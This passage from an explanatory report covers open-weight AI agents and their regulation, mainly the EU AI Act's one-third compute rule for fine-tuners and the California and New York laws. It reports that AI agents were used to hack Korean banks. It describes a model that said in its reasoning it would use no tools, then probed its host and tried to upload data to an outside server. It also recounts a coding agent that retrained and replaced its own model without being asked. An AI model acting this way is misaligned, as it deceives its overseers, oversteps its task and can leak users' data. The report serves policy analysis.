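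The clearest case of harm came to light in South Korea on 30 September. Attackers broke into at least seven banks and other financial companies and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, describes it as the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker used ARTEX, an autonomous tool for testing network defenses, with the model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code.

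All of these are ready-made products, so the attacker may not have trained anything. It is also hard to say how much the open weights mattered, because the attacker had alternatives such as Grok. An attack on a live network leaves traces even when the model runs in private, and investigators had evidence to follow, including 33 internet addresses.

Open-weight agents can also do things that neither their developers nor their users asked for. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a security test in which the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the computer had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string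 to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the upload.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. From that rate, Cohere calculates that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts a week. The calculation assumes that the service's work resembles Cohere's tests.

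Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own network command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of cases, the model targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. These rates are weak evidence of how often the model would start such a command unprompted, and critics argued that Cohere had steered the model.

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. It also has a commercial interest because it sells models that compete with Qwen, as Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that outside researchers favor an innocent explanation. If Alibaba's training environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, RL could have taught the model to save files there by default. Cohere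 co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

This explanation seems the most likely, since a deliberate attempt to steal data would gain little from uploading a test string. But a leftover habit can also leak data. Cohere is right that running a model on one's own servers doesn't by itself keep data on them. A scaffold that carries out every command can send data out, so whoever runs the agent has to restrict its network access.

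The person running an agent can lose track of which model it is using. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes how a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the open-weight model it shared with an application, without being asked.

### The dispute over release

The Republican chairmen of the two House committees object mainly to American dependence on China, not to open weights as such. They compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want an American open-weight alternative, a record of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract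 work and sensitive infrastructure.

The committees' evidence on dependence is mixed. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. That is substantial work, but much less than replacing a phone network. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

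On hacking, the chairmen write that no one can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas. Their example is Zhipu's newest model. An American developer judged it comparable at writing exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to the six months previously assumed and within AISI's July estimate. It is more worrying that an ability one company thought too dangerous to release was available for download five months later.

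Defenders of open release cite its benefits. A 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency, lists a wider range of people doing AI research, less market power for a few large companies, and the option of using a model without sharing data with anyone. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* adds that open-source AI grew out of principles of collaboration and transparency. On harms, defenders argue from marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani considered this separately for each harm. He saw clear evidence of added harm from abusive images made with open image models. For voice-cloning scams, he thought the added harm still partly depended on how well existing defenses worked.

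This reasoning requires evidence and keeps regulators from banning something useful out of general fear. But the evidence on agents has changed since 2024. Open-weight models have completed simulated attacks, and a real intruder has used them against banks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. However, an American limit based on capability would not bind a Chinese developer.

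Others want someone other than the developer to oversee testing before release. Transformer credits OpenAI for its worst-case test of gpt-oss, but objects that the company judged the results by its own rules and against a standard that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends both testing and public investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse, and supports openness where people can manage the risks.

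Testing is most useful before release because a developer can't recall the weights afterwards. In a statement that LexisNexis (2026) reprinted, Microsoft says it already assesses "self-hosted, and tool-calling scenarios" before release. Even if a poor result doesn't block a release, a few weeks' notice would let banks and software makers fix weaknesses before anyone could download the model.

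## What the law asks of someone who fine-tunes a model

Fine-tuning divides responsibility for an agent between the developer that released the model and the person who trained it further. The European Union's AI Act handles this mainly through its definition of a provider, which is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider doesn't have to charge money or be based in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only in exceptional cases, even though someone who trains Qwen3-32B on agent trajectories and publishes the result under a new name would seem to fit the definition. Projects like SERA and DeepSWE fall far below the Commission's threshold.

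### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. According to the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicator for this is training compute:

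C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, it is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ above which the Act presumes such risk. For any other model, it is 3.3 × 10²², a third of the 10²³ above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

Anyone whose modification crosses the threshold must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. A free and open-source license removes the documentation duty but not the other two. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. Whatever the license, the new provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and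 report serious incidents.

The rule applies only to those who fine-tune a model someone else developed. When Alibaba fine-tunes its own Qwen model for agent work, the Commission treats this as part of the same model's lifecycle, and Alibaba's existing duties continue. Keeping a model in-house does not always exempt a company either, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

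The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the deciding test, but notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could therefore decide that a modification below that figure had changed a model's capabilities significantly. Until the court rules, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

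In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation delayed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change the articles on the classification and duties of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose model duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

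### The test applied to SERA

Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which the Commission also accepts, gives

6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²⁴. The table compares this with the two coding agents that started from Qwen3-32B, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and $2 an hour for each H100.

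| | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for Qwen3-32B | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $3.3 million |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | $46,000 |
| DeepSWE | 1.3 × 10²² | $18,400 |
| SERA, 40 GPU-days | 1.4 × 10²¹ | $1,920 |

SERA falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 1,700, so the result would hold even if the token count for Qwen3 were badly wrong. DeepSWE falls short by a factor of about 180. The fallback is about 70 times stricter than the ordinary threshold here, so a modifier has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute. This is usually possible with an open-weight model, because the number of parameters is public and developers often publish the number of tokens.

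For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, so generating synthetic data doesn't count. Training accounted for about 30% of SERA's cost per trajectory, or 12 of the 40 GPU-days. The threshold is nearly 6,000 times that amount.

The count is broader for a model with systemic risk. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a teacher model writes 100 trajectories and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate data that anyone can download doesn't count, so SERA's published trajectories would be left out. The compute used to train the teacher never counts, although much of a student's new skill comes from the teacher.

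When a modifier updates all of a model's parameters, the number of parameters cancels out of the formula, and the test becomes whether the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Qwen3, that threshold is 12 trillion tokens. SERA's best model trained three times on 25,224 trajectories of at most about 32,000 tokens each, for a total of at most about 2.4 billion tokens. A million trajectories of that length, also used three times, would total about 100 billion.

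The threshold therefore doesn't register the kind of training that turns a model into an agent. SERA's gains took only about 0.02% of the original compute. A rich misuser might not cross the line either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million H100-hours, so a modifier could use up to 700,000 hours, worth $1.4 million. The imagined attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study had a seven-figure budget, and at the bottom of that range would stay below the threshold. (Someone planning an attack would hardly file the paperwork anyway.)

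Training Qwen3-32B also took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act doesn't presume that the model has systemic risk. Unless the Commission classifies it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, neither Alibaba nor a modifier like Ai2 has to assess what harm an agent built from it could do.

For larger models, more of the responsibility stays with the original provider, which must keep assessing systemic risk throughout the model's life. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including cheap agent training and the removal of refusals. If so, a developer of a powerful open-weight model in Europe has a legal reason to run something like OpenAI's worst-case test, though this isn't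 explicit in the guidelines.

### Why the threshold is so high

The Commission wanted to spare the many small developers who adapt existing models. It borrowed the principle from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an important change to its performance, purpose or type. It chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large and small models unequally. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion, calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach.

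Compute is also a convenient basis for regulation, since a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs produce more capable models, which bring greater risks, but recommends that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures.

That argument is much stronger for original training than for fine-tuning, where a small amount of well-chosen data can add a skill that trillions of general tokens did not. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes a related objection, that a model's abilities depend on data quality and later optimization as well as on compute. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but the coding agents support its objection.

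The relative threshold also has odd effects. It rises with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so doubling a model's original training data doubles the compute an outsider can use to modify it without becoming a provider. And several people could modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original training compute, even if together they used far more than that. The guidelines don't explain how to treat this case.

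Other rules would also have problems. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that people who modify models can make rules for the original developers ineffective by adding capabilities or weakening safety features. But it also notes that these people are numerous and diverse, which makes direct obligations hard to design. A test based on capabilities would require every modifier to evaluate the model for dangerous skills, which could easily cost a small project more than the fine-tuning. Leaving most modifiers alone seems reasonable, but only if somebody else checks what the agent is used for.

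### Duties of whoever deploys the agent

The Act regulates AI systems separately from models, and the amount of training doesn't affect the rules for systems. A company that builds an agent into a product is the provider of a system, and an organization that uses the agent in its work is a deployer. One company can be both. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July 2026 changes softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes.

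Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes guidelines from 20 July 2026 under which an agent that interacts with people must also disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If an agent might plausibly interact with people, its provider must design it to make these disclosures by default. An agent that emails Dana about a meeting would have to say that it is an AI writing for her colleague.

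Whether the heaviest duties apply depends on the agent's purpose. Using AI to rank job applicants is high-risk, for example, while using it to find discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

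These rules could require far more of a small fine-tuner than the rule for models does. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A team selling a general office agent would therefore need to state clearly that it is not for those uses. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties, for instance by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. National authorities supervise most deployers, while the Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

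Two new bans are examples of another way to write rules for modified models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems for making child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the European Union's regulation, the release method is a factor, including open-source release, and safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". So an original developer probably doesn't have to make its safeguards survive determined fine-tuning. But someone who fine-tunes a model to produce such material and offers it as a system breaks the law however little compute they used, and so does a deployer who uses the system to produce it.

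### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to far larger models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times the amount used to train Qwen3-32B. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and other material modifications count toward the total, which matters for a developer that does a great deal of RL after the original training but makes no difference for a project like SERA.

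Fine-tuning another company's frontier model with little computing power would probably not make someone a frontier developer either, because the statute's definition depends on the computing power the developer itself used. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These duties include publishing a safety framework, updating it every year and reporting assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025).

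SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of its own frontier model. The law is less clear about what the developer must assess about versions that other people make. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain severe harms, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. Since a company that publishes weights can foresee that people will fine-tune them, its assessment should arguably cover the fine-tuned models.

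New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 addressed modification more directly, covering some models distilled from a frontier model and requiring large developers to test whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so it probably counts fine-tuning in much the same way. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

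Neither state's law would cover a small team that turns Qwen3-32B into an agent. But California's legislature writes in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.
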